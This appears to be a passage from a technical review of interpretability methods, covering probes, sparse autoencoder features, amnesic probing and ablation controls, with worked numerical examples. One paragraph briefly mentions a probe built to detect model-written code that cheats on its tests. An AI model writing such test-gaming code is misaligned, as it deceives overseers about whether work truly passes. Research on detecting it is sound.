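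In the standard theory of knockoffs, a feature counts as irrelevant if it adds no information about the class once all the other features are known. If two features are exact duplicates, both count as irrelevant, even if each identifies the class perfectly, because neither adds information once the other is known. Enkhbayar's conclusion that about 75% of the features he examined represent noise or spurious correlations is therefore stronger than the method supports, particularly for features that fire together.

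Near-duplicates can also weaken the test for every other feature. Enkhbayar's procedure uses one constant to set how much all the knockoffs may differ from their originals, and a single pair of nearly identical features forces this constant close to zero. The knockoffs then become near-copies of the real features, and W can no longer separate informative features from irrelevant ones. Enkhbayar suggests that future work could select groups of features first and then test the members of each group. Co-activation would be useful for forming the groups, since a group can pass the test even when no member adds information about the class beyond what the others provide.

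## Information that is present and information that is used

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, point out that grass may be prominent in a network's activations for a photograph of a St Bernard without helping the network to recognise the breed. Suppose a "grass" feature fires more often on St Bernards than on other dogs. Three statements about it are easy to confuse:

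- The class is decodable from the feature: knowing the feature's activation makes it easier to guess the class.
- A probe gives the feature weight: the output of a classifier that a researcher trained on the layer changes with the feature's contribution.
- The network's decision depends on the feature: the network's own margin changes with the feature's contribution.

Mutual information between features and the class is evidence only that the class can be decoded from them. A probe's weights are not much better evidence about the network, because they depend on how the researcher trained the probe. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a logistic regression probe for truthfulness that differed only in how strongly they penalised large weights. Every version had a training accuracy between 98 and 100%, but only about 4 of the 30 features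 with the most weight under the strongest penalty were also in the top 30 without a penalty.

### Exact contributions under a linear last layer

With a linear last layer, each feature i adds its own term, zᵢ(u·dᵢ), to the margin, where u = w − v is the difference between the weights of the two classes. Setting zᵢ to zero removes only this term, so the margin falls by exactly zᵢ(u·dᵢ), regardless of which other features are firing.

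Two features that always fire together can differ completely in this term. For example, a layer might have only two numbers, with decoder directions (1, 0) for "wheel" and (0, 1) for "road". The class weights are (2, 1) for "car", (0, 1) for "horse" and (2, 0) for "train". On a photograph of a car, both features have an activation of 3.

| | "Wheel" adds | "Road" adds |
|---|---|---|
| Score of "car" | 6 | 3 |
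| Score of "horse" | 0 | 3 |
| Score of "train" | 6 | 0 |
| Margin of "car" over "horse" | 6 | 0 |
| Margin of "car" over "train" | 0 | 3 |

If "wheel" and "road" have equal activations on every image, they give the same information about the class. Yet only "wheel" affects the choice between a car and a horse. "Road" raises the scores of both classes equally, because its direction is at right angles to u = (2, 0). Only "road" affects the choice between a car and a train. Whether a classifier uses a feature can therefore depend on which classes it is choosing between.

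Fel and colleagues proved that several common measures of importance are optimal for a linear last layer. The gradient of a class score with respect to zᵢ is w·dᵢ, so multiplying it by the activation gives the feature's exact contribution to that score. Removing the feature changes the score by the same amount. Removing features in order of contribution, largest first, lowers the score as fast as possible. But the proof concerns the score of one class, so "road" would count as important for "car" even in a choice between a car and a horse. *VisionLogic* (2025) instead tracks the margin over every other class as it adds up the contributions of single coordinates of the last activation vector, largest first.

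A feature can also affect the margin without changing the decision. Flovik found a "tower" feature in ResNet-18 that fired on both churches and tower-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected churches. Flovik attributes this to churches having other supporting features, such as stained glass and steeples. Removing a feature that contributes 2 to the margin changes the decision if the total margin is 1.5, but not if it is 8.

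Flovik suppressed the "tower" feature by shrinking the last layer's weights on the coordinates where the feature's decoder direction is large. This also weakens other features that use those coordinates, so part of the effect on petrol pumps may come from them. They may also account for part of a slight rise in accuracy on chain saws, which Flovik interprets as a sign that the "tower" feature inhibits that class.

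### Gradients in deeper layers

At an earlier layer, the margin is a nonlinear function m of the activation vector, and a feature's effect depends on the rest of the vector. Researchers can estimate the effect of removing a feature from the gradient ∇m, which gives the rate at which the margin changes with each number in x:

m(x − zᵢdᵢ) ≈ m(x) − zᵢ(∇m·dᵢ)

For a linear last layer, ∇m is always w − v and the estimate is exact. In deeper layers, the gradient varies between inputs, and the estimate is reliable only for small changes. Researchers use it mainly because one backward pass gives an estimate for every feature, whereas measuring the effects exactly takes a separate run for each.

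Removing a feature is often a large change, so the gradient-based estimate of its effect can be too low or too high. Suppose a feature has an activation of 3 and the margin depends on it as min(z, 1). The margin is saturated, meaning it has reached its ceiling, so the gradient is zero and the estimated drop is 0, but removing the feature lowers the margin from 1 to 0. If the margin is max(0, z − 2) instead, the gradient is 1 and the estimated drop is 3, but the actual drop is 1. Averaging the gradient over all activations from 3 down to 0 corrects both errors. The average is 1/3 in both cases, and multiplying it by 3 gives the correct drop of 1. However, this takes several passes through the network.

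*AtP* (2024) describes another kind of error in attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how the output would change if an activation from one input replaced the activation from another. A component can affect the output both directly and through later components, and the two effects may nearly cancel. For example, if the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. If the size of the indirect effect is overestimated by 10%, the estimated total falls to 0.1, and a researcher might dismiss the component. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) describes Guided-AP, which measures a few effects exactly and uses the errors in their estimates to correct the others.

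How well gradients predict the effects of an intervention also depends on the intervention. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, multiplied gradients by activations to score features in Gemma-2-2B. The scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the exact effects of patching, but only 0.36 with the effects of setting features to zero and 0.19 with the effects of setting them to their average. The last correlation could be due to chance.

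Sarkar and Deka also compared how many features fire with how many affect the output. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, 15,973 fired on more than one input in 10,000, and 328 had an estimated effect on the output above a threshold chosen to select the top 2%. In a dictionary 64 times as large, 249,566 features fired and 1,427 passed the same threshold. The number of firing features grew 15.6-fold, while the number of influential features grew 4.35-fold. Part of this difference may come from larger dictionaries splitting an influential feature into several that each fall below the threshold. Even so, the counts suggest that most features that fire have little effect on the output, at least by this estimate.

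### Amnesic probing

Researchers distinguished encoded information from used information before sparse autoencoders became common. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from the networks' sentence vectors with 78 to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Probe accuracy was about the same for networks trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs.

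Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When networks started with random vectors instead, the accuracy was only 60 to 63%. A layer can therefore contain information from earlier training even if that information is irrelevant to its current task.

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed removing the information and checking whether the network performs worse. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property on the last layer of BERT, a language model, and deleted the directions the probe used. They repeated this until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common answer. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's output layer, which predicts words, and compared the result with that of deleting the same number of random directions. All values in the table are percentages.

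| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common answer | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Elazar and colleagues found that probes could easily detect phrase boundaries in BERT, but removing this information did not make word prediction worse when BERT could see the word it had to predict. When they hid the word, removing the information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions instead lowered it to 57.3%. So whether a network uses a property can depend on the task, even at the same layer.

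The method works only if it removes the property and little else. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test for three properties. For two, deleting random directions did more damage than deleting the property. For example, with 45 part-of-speech types, the original method took 765 projections and reduced word-prediction accuracy to 14.6%, but the same number of random projections reduced it to 4.9%. Mean projection, which deletes one direction per type based on the average activations, needed only 45 projections and reduced accuracy to 65.4%, compared with 93.9% for random directions. Removing the property more precisely therefore had a smaller effect but gave much better evidence that BERT uses it.

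Removing too little information is also a problem. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of an activation vector (y, y), which contains the class y twice. Two features that always fire together, one for each coordinate, could produce such a vector. If a researcher deletes the first coordinate because a probe uses it, a new probe can still recover y from the second. The network fails if it also used the first coordinate, even though y is still present, but is unaffected if it used the second, even though it depends on y. Neither result shows whether the network could work without y.

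Jiang found the same problem in small networks trained on tasks such as deciding whether a string of digits contains an odd number of ones. On two such tasks, deleting the direction of a single probe reduced performance by at most 4.9%. Jiang then deleted the directions of successive probes, up to 100 of the layer's 128. In nine of ten combinations of task and network, this removed 78 to 98% of the accuracy above chance, compared with at most 4% for random directions. The networks depended on the information, although deleting one direction had suggested that they didn't.

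One training run was an exception. After Jiang deleted 23 directions, a new probe performed close to chance, but the network still solved the task. The network may not have needed the information at that layer, or may have kept it in a form that linear probes cannot detect.

Larger language models also keep such information in several directions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that deleting a set of directions for the language of a text reduced a probe's accuracy to between 24 and 36% in three models, while newly trained probes stayed above 99.7%. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) studied the language model Minerva-7B, where a probe could tell true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy. Deleting the probe's direction changed the model's output in only three cases, no more than an unrelated control did, and the study concludes that this direction does not control the output.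 However, Minerva-7B could still depend on the same information in other directions.

### Probe features and a True/False decision

Tiwari and colleagues tested whether the autoencoder features that matter to a probe also matter to the network. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct statements about topics such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and instructed it to answer incorrectly. They defined the margin as the score of "True" minus the score of "False". They took layer 20 activations from the last token of the prompt and used an autoencoder with 16,384 features. Their probe, a single direction, separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98.

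They ranked the features by probe alignment and by sensitivity. Probe alignment is the absolute value of p·dᵢ, where p is the direction of the probe. Sensitivity is the absolute value of the gradient of the True/False margin with respect to a feature's activation, averaged over the statements. The two rankings shared 2 features in the top 16, 12 in the top 100 and 22 in the top 200. The overlap in the top 100 is more than chance would give, which is fewer than one feature, but most of the features that ranked high for probe alignment did not rank high for sensitivity.

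Next, they removed sets of features and counted how many answers changed. Removing 16 "shared" features, which ranked high on both lists, flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing the same number of "probe-only" features flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe's output, however, shifted more without the probe-only features (a relative 0.24) than without the shared ones (0.05). The model always answered either "True" or "False", so the flips did not come from garbled output.

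The order was the same in other samples, but the gap was sometimes smaller. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the shared set flipped 12.2% of answers and the probe-only set 8.5%.

The shared features had an advantage from the start, because Tiwari and colleagues had selected them partly for the sensitivity of the same margin that the experiment measured. This makes a set chosen by gradient alone an important comparison, and they included one. They also included an "activation-aware" set, chosen by training a sparse mask to reproduce the probe's output from the features' actual contributions. Each set in this comparison has 16 features.

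| Set | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Activation-aware | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The gradient-only set flipped fewer than half as many answers as the shared set, so sensitivity alone doesn't explain the result. But the gradient ranking ignores how strongly a feature fires, and removing a feature with zero activation has no effect, however large its gradient. Ranking features by gradient times activation would have been a stronger test. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the shared set does better because its features are both active and aligned with the probe. However, neither ranking accounts for activation, so it isn't clear why their overlap would select active features.

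Tiwari and colleagues chose the activation-aware set without using the network's margin, yet it flipped the most answers and shifted the probe's output the most. The features that contributed most to the probe's output therefore did matter to the network. Only 3 of them were among the 16 most aligned features, because the alignment ranking used p·dᵢ and left out the activation zᵢ. A feature with an alignment of 0.5 and an activation of 10 contributes more to the probe's output than one with an alignment of 2 and an activation of 1.

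Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, so the network uses that direction. The other answers may not have flipped because they had large margins or because the network relied on similar information in other directions.

The random set is a weak control because, although it has the right number of features, they seem to contribute very little. Removing them hardly changed the model's output probabilities. The set most aligned with the probe is a better control for the size of the disturbance. Removing it took away 13.9% of the length of the activation vector, compared with 5.7% for the shared set, but flipped fewer answers.

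### The direction of the flips and the size of the set

In a test with 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues explain this imbalance by saying that the features provide evidence for "True". The imbalance is also partly due to the model having originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements and "False" to only 90. Removing the features flipped 12% of the original "True" answers and 4% of the original "False" answers.

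Accuracy on these statements fell from 40.3 to 33.0%, so about 74 of the 90 flips turned a correct answer into an incorrect one. Most of the flips were therefore on true statements, as expected if the features carried evidence of truth. But the model had been told to answer incorrectly, so its "True" answers to true statements may have had small margins. If so, a uniform push towards "False" would have flipped those answers first, whatever the features represented.

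As Tiwari and colleagues removed shared features in order of importance, the percentage of answers that flipped rose to 31% at 96 features, then fell to 10% when they removed all 126. The average margin fell from 2.28 to 0.10, then recovered to 1.87. Both rankings use absolute values, so a set can include features that favour "True" and features that favour "False", and their effects can cancel. A low flip rate for a large set is therefore poor evidence that its features don't matter. The change in the margin from removing each feature would be more informative.

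### When the autoencoder misses what the probe uses

In the language model Qwen3-8B, Tiwari and colleagues also tried their method on a probe that detects code written to cheat on its tests. The autoencoder's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's margin, and the other 74% was in the reconstruction error. Removing the features most aligned with the probe changed about a third of its predictions on reconstructed activations, but almost none on the original ones. Even the probe therefore hardly depended on these features, although they had considerable weight in it.

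*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that two reconstructions with the same error can preserve different information for linear probes. Deshpande also trained autoencoders on GPT-2 to preserve more of the information that such probes can extract. Probes retrained on the reconstructions gave predictions 10.6 to 11.4% closer to those of probes on the original activations, while reconstruction error stayed about the same. But GPT-2 did worse at completing sentences with the right name when it used these reconstructions in place of its original activations. Unlike the retrained probes, its later layers stayed fixed and could not adapt to the reconstructions.

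### Toxicity and the next word

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, found a sharper separation between probe and output than Tiwari and colleagues did. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the output of part of the network instead of reconstructing its input. For each prompt, they traced which transcoder features influenced a probe's score and which influenced the next word's score.

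In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that influenced only the toxicity probe reduced the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the most likely next word in any prompt. Removing the features that influenced only the next word changed that word in every prompt, while the probe's score fell by less than 1. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the next word in 25% of prompts and removing the features that influenced both changed it in 67%.

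The next word is a less suitable test here than the True/False answer because it may be unrelated to the probe's concept. In one of Palit and colleagues' examples, a harassment report quotes a toxic message, and the model may then predict the harmless word "removed", which is not a decision about whether the message is toxic. If someone asked the model to label the message, its answer might well depend on the same features the probe uses.

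## Removing a single feature

Ablation, which removes a feature's contribution, is the most direct test of whether a decision depends on that feature. If "wheel" and "road" both fire on a photograph, a researcher can remove one feature's contribution, leave the other in place and see whether the network still classifies the photograph as "car". The result can depend on what value replaces the feature's activation, where in the image or text it is replaced, and which inputs are included in the average.

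### The procedure

Ablation has five steps for each input:

1. Run the network, and record its margin and the activation vector x at every token or image patch of the autoencoder's layer.
2. Encode each x to find the activation zᵢ of the chosen feature.
3. Subtract zᵢdᵢ from x wherever the feature fires, and leave the rest of x as it was, including the reconstruction error.
4. Run the remaining layers on the edited vectors.
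5. Record how much the margin fell and whether the decision changed.

Repeating this over many inputs gives the average drop in the margin and the share of flipped decisions.

Small coding mistakes can remove the wrong thing. The autoencoders Li trained on image networks work on rescaled activations, so Li has to multiply each feature's contribution by the scaling factor before subtracting it. With a TopK autoencoder, encoding the edited vector a second time lets another feature become active in place of the removed one. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, describes a more serious error in existing code for removing attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. The code set a slice of the attention layer's output to zero after the layer had already mixed the heads together. In GPT-2 Small, the measured effects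 had a correlation of only 0.06 with those from the correct method, and the two methods shared none of their five most important heads.

Counting only flipped decisions misses many effects. GPT-2 Small answered 99.5% of Huang's word-copying questions correctly and none of the arithmetic questions. Removing a head could not lower its arithmetic accuracy, and could make it much less confident on the copying task without changing an answer. The log-probability of the correct answer can fall in both cases. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) use a margin for the same reason in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. Their task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", and the margin is the log-probability of "Mary" minus that of "John". It can reveal a component that consistently helps, even if removing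 that component alone never changes the answer.

### Keeping the reconstruction error

Many researchers replace x with the edited reconstruction, x̂ − zᵢdᵢ, instead of editing x itself. This also removes the reconstruction error. If m is the margin as a function of the layer's activations, the drop from the original margin then has two parts:

m(x) − m(x̂ − zᵢdᵢ) = [m(x) − m(x̂)] + [m(x̂) − m(x̂ − zᵢdᵢ)]

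The first bracket is the distortion from the autoencoder, and the second is the effect of removing the feature. Suppose the margin is 4 in the original network, 3.2 after reconstruction, and 3 when the feature is also removed. The total drop is 1, but removing the feature accounts for only 0.2 of it.

The distortion varies widely between studies. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, trained an autoencoder on the image half of CLIP and tested it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell from 68.25% with the original activations to 64.82% with the reconstruction, before they had removed any feature. In *Steering Sparse Autoencoder Latents to Control Dynamic Head Pruning in Vision Transformers* (2026), reconstruction lowered accuracy by only 0.12%, though even that may be more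 than the effect of removing one feature.

Researchers who work with reconstructions can correct for the distortion by using the reconstruction as the baseline. Hoang and colleagues do this when they measure the effects of single features. They compare x̂ − zᵢdᵢ with x̂, so the two runs differ only in that feature. With a linear last layer, the drop is exactly the same as when the error stays in place, but in deeper layers it can differ. Editing x is better for explaining why the network made a particular decision, because it leaves the rest of the original activation vector unchanged.

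### Zero, mean and resampled values

Subtracting a feature's whole contribution sets its activation to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) objects that zero is an arbitrary value for components such as attention heads, because there is no reason to expect it to be their neutral state. The objection is weaker for a feature that is inactive on most inputs, since zero is its usual value. But if features A and B always fire together, the later layers have never received B's contribution without A's, and some of the effect of removing A may come from this unfamiliar combination.

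One alternative is mean ablation, which sets the feature to its average activation r over a reference set. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, write the change as (r − zᵢ)dᵢ. Another is resampling, which replaces the feature's activation with its activation on a randomly chosen input. The table shows how much each method changes the activation of two invented features, each with an activation of 5 whenever it fires.

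| | Rare feature (fires on 1% of inputs) | Frequent feature (fires on 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 0.05 | 4.5 |
| Zero, where it fires | −5 | −5 |
| Mean, where it fires | −4.95 | −0.5 |
| Resampled, where it fires | −5 in 99% of draws, otherwise 0 | −5 in 10% of draws, otherwise 0 |
| Zero, where it is silent | 0 | 0 |
| Mean, where it is silent | +0.05 | +4.5 |
| Resampled, where it is silent | +5 in 1% of draws, otherwise 0 | +5 in 90% of draws, otherwise 0 |

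All three methods do nearly the same thing to the rare feature on inputs where it fires, but they test different things for the frequent feature. Setting the frequent feature to zero tests whether the decision depends on its contribution being present, while setting it to its mean tests whether the decision depends on how its activation varies from input to input. Mean ablation and resampling also change the activation on inputs where the feature was inactive, so an average over all inputs will include the effects of adding the feature as well as removing it.

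The reference set for the mean also matters. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes a separate mean for each position in the text and notes that if one prompt is longer than all the others, the mean at its last position is its own value, so the ablation removes nothing there. The paper also considers optimal ablation, which uses the constant that least reduces the model's performance.

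Setting part of a network to zero sometimes does less damage than setting it to its mean, and sometimes more. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that zeroing channels in convolutional image networks did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found the opposite for the components of a language model and suggests that zeros push later components outside their normal range. Neither result is about autoencoder features, so measuring a feature's effect against at least two reference values is sensible.

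### Locations and inputs

A feature can fire at many tokens or patches in an input, and removing it at only one of them may miss most of its effect. Guo and colleagues studied features chosen for their association with a language model's answers. In GPT-2 and two Gemma models, about a third of the cases had a noticeable estimated effect on the answer, although a probe that read only the last token predicted almost none. Almost none of these features fired on the last token. They affected the answer from earlier positions, so removing them only at the last token would have shown no effect.

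Averaging over all inputs can hide the effect of a rare feature. If a feature fires on 2% of inputs and removing it lowers the margin by 1 on each of them, the average drop is 0.02 over all inputs and 1 over the inputs where it fires. The first average measures how much the feature matters to the classifier's overall behaviour, and the second measures how much it matters when it is active. Effects in opposite directions on different inputs can also cancel in the average.

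Multiplying a feature's average activation by the margin's average sensitivity to it is also the wrong way to estimate the average effect of removing the feature. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on one prompt in ten and 0 on the rest, and the margin falls by 1 per unit removed on that prompt but doesn't change on the others. The average drop is 1, but multiplying the average activation of 1 by the average sensitivity of 0.1 gives only 0.1. Guo and colleagues found that for a substantial share of features, this calculation leaves out a larger part of the estimated effect than it includes.

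A feature's association with an answer may reveal little about its effect. In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that ranked first by association hardly changed this probability. Removing the one that ranked 23rd changed the activations only a quarter as much but raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering the probability of the correct answer. Guo and colleagues picked the example after seeing their overall results, so although it shows that such cases exist, it doesn't indicate how common they are.

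### Eight features in an aircraft classifier

In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) compared removing a feature with blurring the part of the image where it fires. Sharma trained an image network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, to sort photographs into 70 families of aircraft, and it reached a test accuracy of 92.2%. Its last feature layer has one activation vector for each location in a 7 × 7 grid. Sharma trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on these vectors and picked eight features that looked interpretable, including ones for landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings.

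For each feature, Sharma used the 50 test patches on which it fired most strongly. The margin was the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. To remove a feature, Sharma set it to zero and then decoded, using the unedited reconstruction as the baseline. The controls were removing a randomly chosen feature and blurring a randomly chosen part of the same image.

| Intervention | Margin drop | Decisions flipped | Margin drop in control | Decisions flipped in control |
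|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the feature at one location | 0.007 | 0% | 0.000 | 0% |
| Remove the feature at all 49 locations | 0.113 | 0% | 0.001 | 0% |
| Blur one patch | 0.623 | 1.5% | 0.110 | 0.5% |
| Blur a 3 × 3 block of patches | 4.909 | 22.0% | 1.106 | 4.5% |

Removing a feature at one location has a tiny effect because the network averages the 49 vectors before it classifies the image, so the edit changes the average by only 1/49 of the feature's contribution there. Removing a feature everywhere lowered the score of the true class about 14 times as much as removing it at its strongest location. If the score responds almost linearly to such small changes, these features must typically fire at 14 or more of the 49 locations, more than would be expected of a feature that represents only landing gear.

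The effect of removal also differed considerably between features. Removing one that fires around the wings and engines of Boeing 747s had the largest effect, lowering the margin by 0.352. Removing the feature for airliner windows lowered the true class's score by 0.074 but the margin by only 0.016, so the feature must have raised the strongest rival's score almost as much, as one would expect since many kinds of airliner have windows. Removing the feature for biplane struts lowered the margin by more than the score (0.186 against 0.121), so it also raised a rival's score.

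Blurring the 3 × 3 block had more than 40 times the effect of removing the feature everywhere, but the two interventions are hard to compare. Blurring affects every feature that responds to that part of the image, and may also add artefacts absent from the network's training images. The comparison with a random block is fairer, and it shows that the places where these features fire matter more than others. Part of the difference may be that the features fire on the aircraft, while some random blocks show mostly sky or runway. A better control would blur another part of the same aircraft.

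Sharma concludes that the evidence for a class is spread over several features and locations. The results fit this conclusion, but the absence of flips adds little support. Even an average drop of 4.9 left 78% of the decisions unchanged, so most of these images probably had margins of several units, and a drop of 0.1 could hardly have flipped the decisions. The random features are also a weak control, because most of them would have been inactive anyway.

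### Larger image classifiers

Lim and colleagues worked at a much larger scale, with 49,152 features and all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each class, they removed the features that were most active on its images from the reconstruction. This lowered accuracy, whereas removing random features had little effect until very many were removed. The features most active on a class therefore carry, at least as a set, information that CLIP uses to recognise it. The random features have the same weakness as Sharma's.

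Accuracy fell to 0.1% with all features removed, but this would have happened whatever the features represented. Without the features or the reconstruction error, only the autoencoder's constant vector remains, and it is the same for every image. The network must then give every image the same answer, which is right for only one class in 1,000. Keeping the reconstruction error would have made this a real test of whether CLIP needs the features.

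Sharma chose features by their appearance and Lim and colleagues by their activity, but a highly active feature can contribute nothing to the margin. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, compared selection by activation with selection by contribution in ResNet-50, also across all 1,000 classes. They removed the network's own channels, not autoencoder features. To select by contribution, they estimated how much each channel added to the winning class's score and looked for groups of channels that contributed together. They could eliminate recognition of a class by removing fewer channels when they selected by contribution than when they selected by activation. Removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on the class "black widow" and had little effect on other classes.

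### Matched controls

A drop in accuracy after removing a feature may only show that any change of that size makes the network work less well. A matched control tests this by removing other features that fire about as often and as strongly. Hoang and colleagues used this control on Gemma-2-2B. In one task, each prompt assigns labels to pairs of words, such as "find" to "produce" and "smell", and then hides one of the pairs among unrelated words. The model has to answer with that pair's label.

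They selected every feature of a TopK autoencoder that fired on the last token in at least 90% of the examples and did so consistently across different prompts. There were nine. They removed all nine at once on the last token, keeping the reconstruction error, and repeated this with 20 sets of nine other features of similar frequency and average strength. Accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4% without the selected features. Without the control features it was 93.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. (The starting accuracy is 100% because they used only examples that the model had answered correctly.)

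The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the controls can't have been perfectly matched. The nine selected features were the only ones that met the criteria, so every control feature must have fired less often or less consistently. The size of the effect also depends on the autoencoder and the task. With a standard ReLU autoencoder, removing 25 selected features in the same task left accuracy at 76.5%, compared with 93.4% for controls. In a copying task, removing five left it at 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for controls. Hoang and colleagues point out that they removed each set as a whole, so the results don't show that every feature in it is necessary.

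The same design works for single components. Huang removed each of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads in turn and chose the five whose removal had the largest effect on one half of the copying examples. On the other half, removing one of these five lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers.

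Huang also tested whether the effect was specific to copying. Removing the same five heads lowered the log-probability on arithmetic questions by about 0.27, two thirds of the effect on copying. The difference between the two effects, 0.139, was larger than for most random sets of heads, but 7.8% of random sets would be expected to show a difference at least as large. In a larger repetition, the difference shrank to 0.056. The heads clearly matter to GPT-2 Small, but much of their importance may be unrelated to copying. A similar test could check whether a feature that seems to matter for one class also matters for other decisions.

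### What a drop in the margin leaves open

If removing a feature lowers the margin more than matched controls do, the decision depended on that feature's contribution, for the inputs tested and relative to the chosen reference value. The decision may not have depended on the concept in the feature's label, because a "wheel" feature may also fire on round headlights, or its contribution may include part of another concept. One way to test the label is to delete the concept's direction from the contribution before removing it, as Chanin and colleagues did with the "short" feature.

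A large effect can even be a by-product of how the autoencoder divides up the activations. Suppose two features contribute (5, 3) and (5, −3) to a layer with two activations, and the margin depends only on the second activation. Together the features add (10, 0), which doesn't affect the margin and so provides no evidence for either class. Removing the first feature leaves (5, −3), which changes the margin.

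Delisle and Tan found strong signs of this in language models with very large activations. In GPT-2, removing a single feature could raise perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 17%. They reproduced 88 to 100% of the average damage in four models by keeping the large component that many features share and removing only the rest of each important feature's contribution. This suggests that the damage comes from upsetting the cancellation between features rather than from losing part of the shared component. The damage is real, but it is better evidence about the autoencoder than about what the model needs.

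Removing one feature also doesn't show whether its partner matters. In the invented example with four decision rules, when A and B both fire on an image, removing A lowers the margin from +1 to −1 under the "only A" rule, which ignores B, and also under the "both" rule, which requires B. Removing B alone distinguishes the two rules, so researchers should test each member of a co-activating pair.

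### Features that never fire, and other null results

Removing a feature has no effect on inputs where it doesn't fire, and absorption is only one reason a feature may not fire when its concept is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured how often this happens in a small artificial network that encodes 32 known concepts in eight numbers and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained two TopK autoencoders with 128 features on the network, a good one with k = 4 and a deliberately poor one with k = 13. For each of the 22 concepts, Bal found the feature whose decoder direction matched best and presented the concept alone in 500 inputs. The matching feature never fired for 2 concepts (9%) in the good autoencoder and for 17 (77%) in the poor one.

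Most of the features in the 77% must have been poor matches for their concepts to begin with, although Bal describes them as passing a common standard for recovering a concept, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. With k = 13, only about 11% of the concepts had a match that close, and Bal names only one of the 17 silent features as reaching 0.90. After Bal retrained both autoencoders under more tightly controlled conditions, 18 concepts in the poor one had a close match, and the matching feature was silent for 3 of them (17%). In the good autoencoder, it was again silent for 2 of 22.

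The two silent matches in the good autoencoder occurred because the network represents some pairs of concepts with opposite directions, and Bal's matching ignored the sign of the cosine similarity. A feature for one concept therefore also counted as an almost perfect match for its opposite, although a feature can fire only on the positive side. Comparing signs would have revealed these cases without any intervention. The directions still affected the network's outputs. When Bal pushed the activations along the negative side of one such direction, the output for the silent concept rose 310 times as much as the other outputs changed on average.

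Bal also checked an autoencoder for GPT-2 with short sets of example texts for 83 concepts. Only seven concepts had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and one of those features never fired on its concept's examples. Seven features are too few to estimate how common this is, but counting how often a feature fires takes very little computation and should be done before any ablation.

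Even when the feature fires, a small effect has many possible explanations. The researcher may have removed the feature at the wrong location, averaged over too many inputs where it was inactive, or counted flipped predictions when the margins were wide. The classifier may also use the concept through the reconstruction error, which ablation leaves in place. Makelov and colleagues test for this by replacing the reconstruction with its average over the task, keeping each input's own error, and comparing the damage with that of replacing the whole activation vector with its average. If the network still performs well when only the error varies, the autoencoder has missed much of what the task requires, and a null result for any one feature is weak evidence that the classifier doesn't use the concept.

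A null result can also occur when the classifier uses the feature but has a substitute for it. Under the "either" rule, if A and B both fire on an image, removing just one of them leaves the margin at +1, while removing both lowers it to −1.

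## Removing features together: backup, conjunction and interaction

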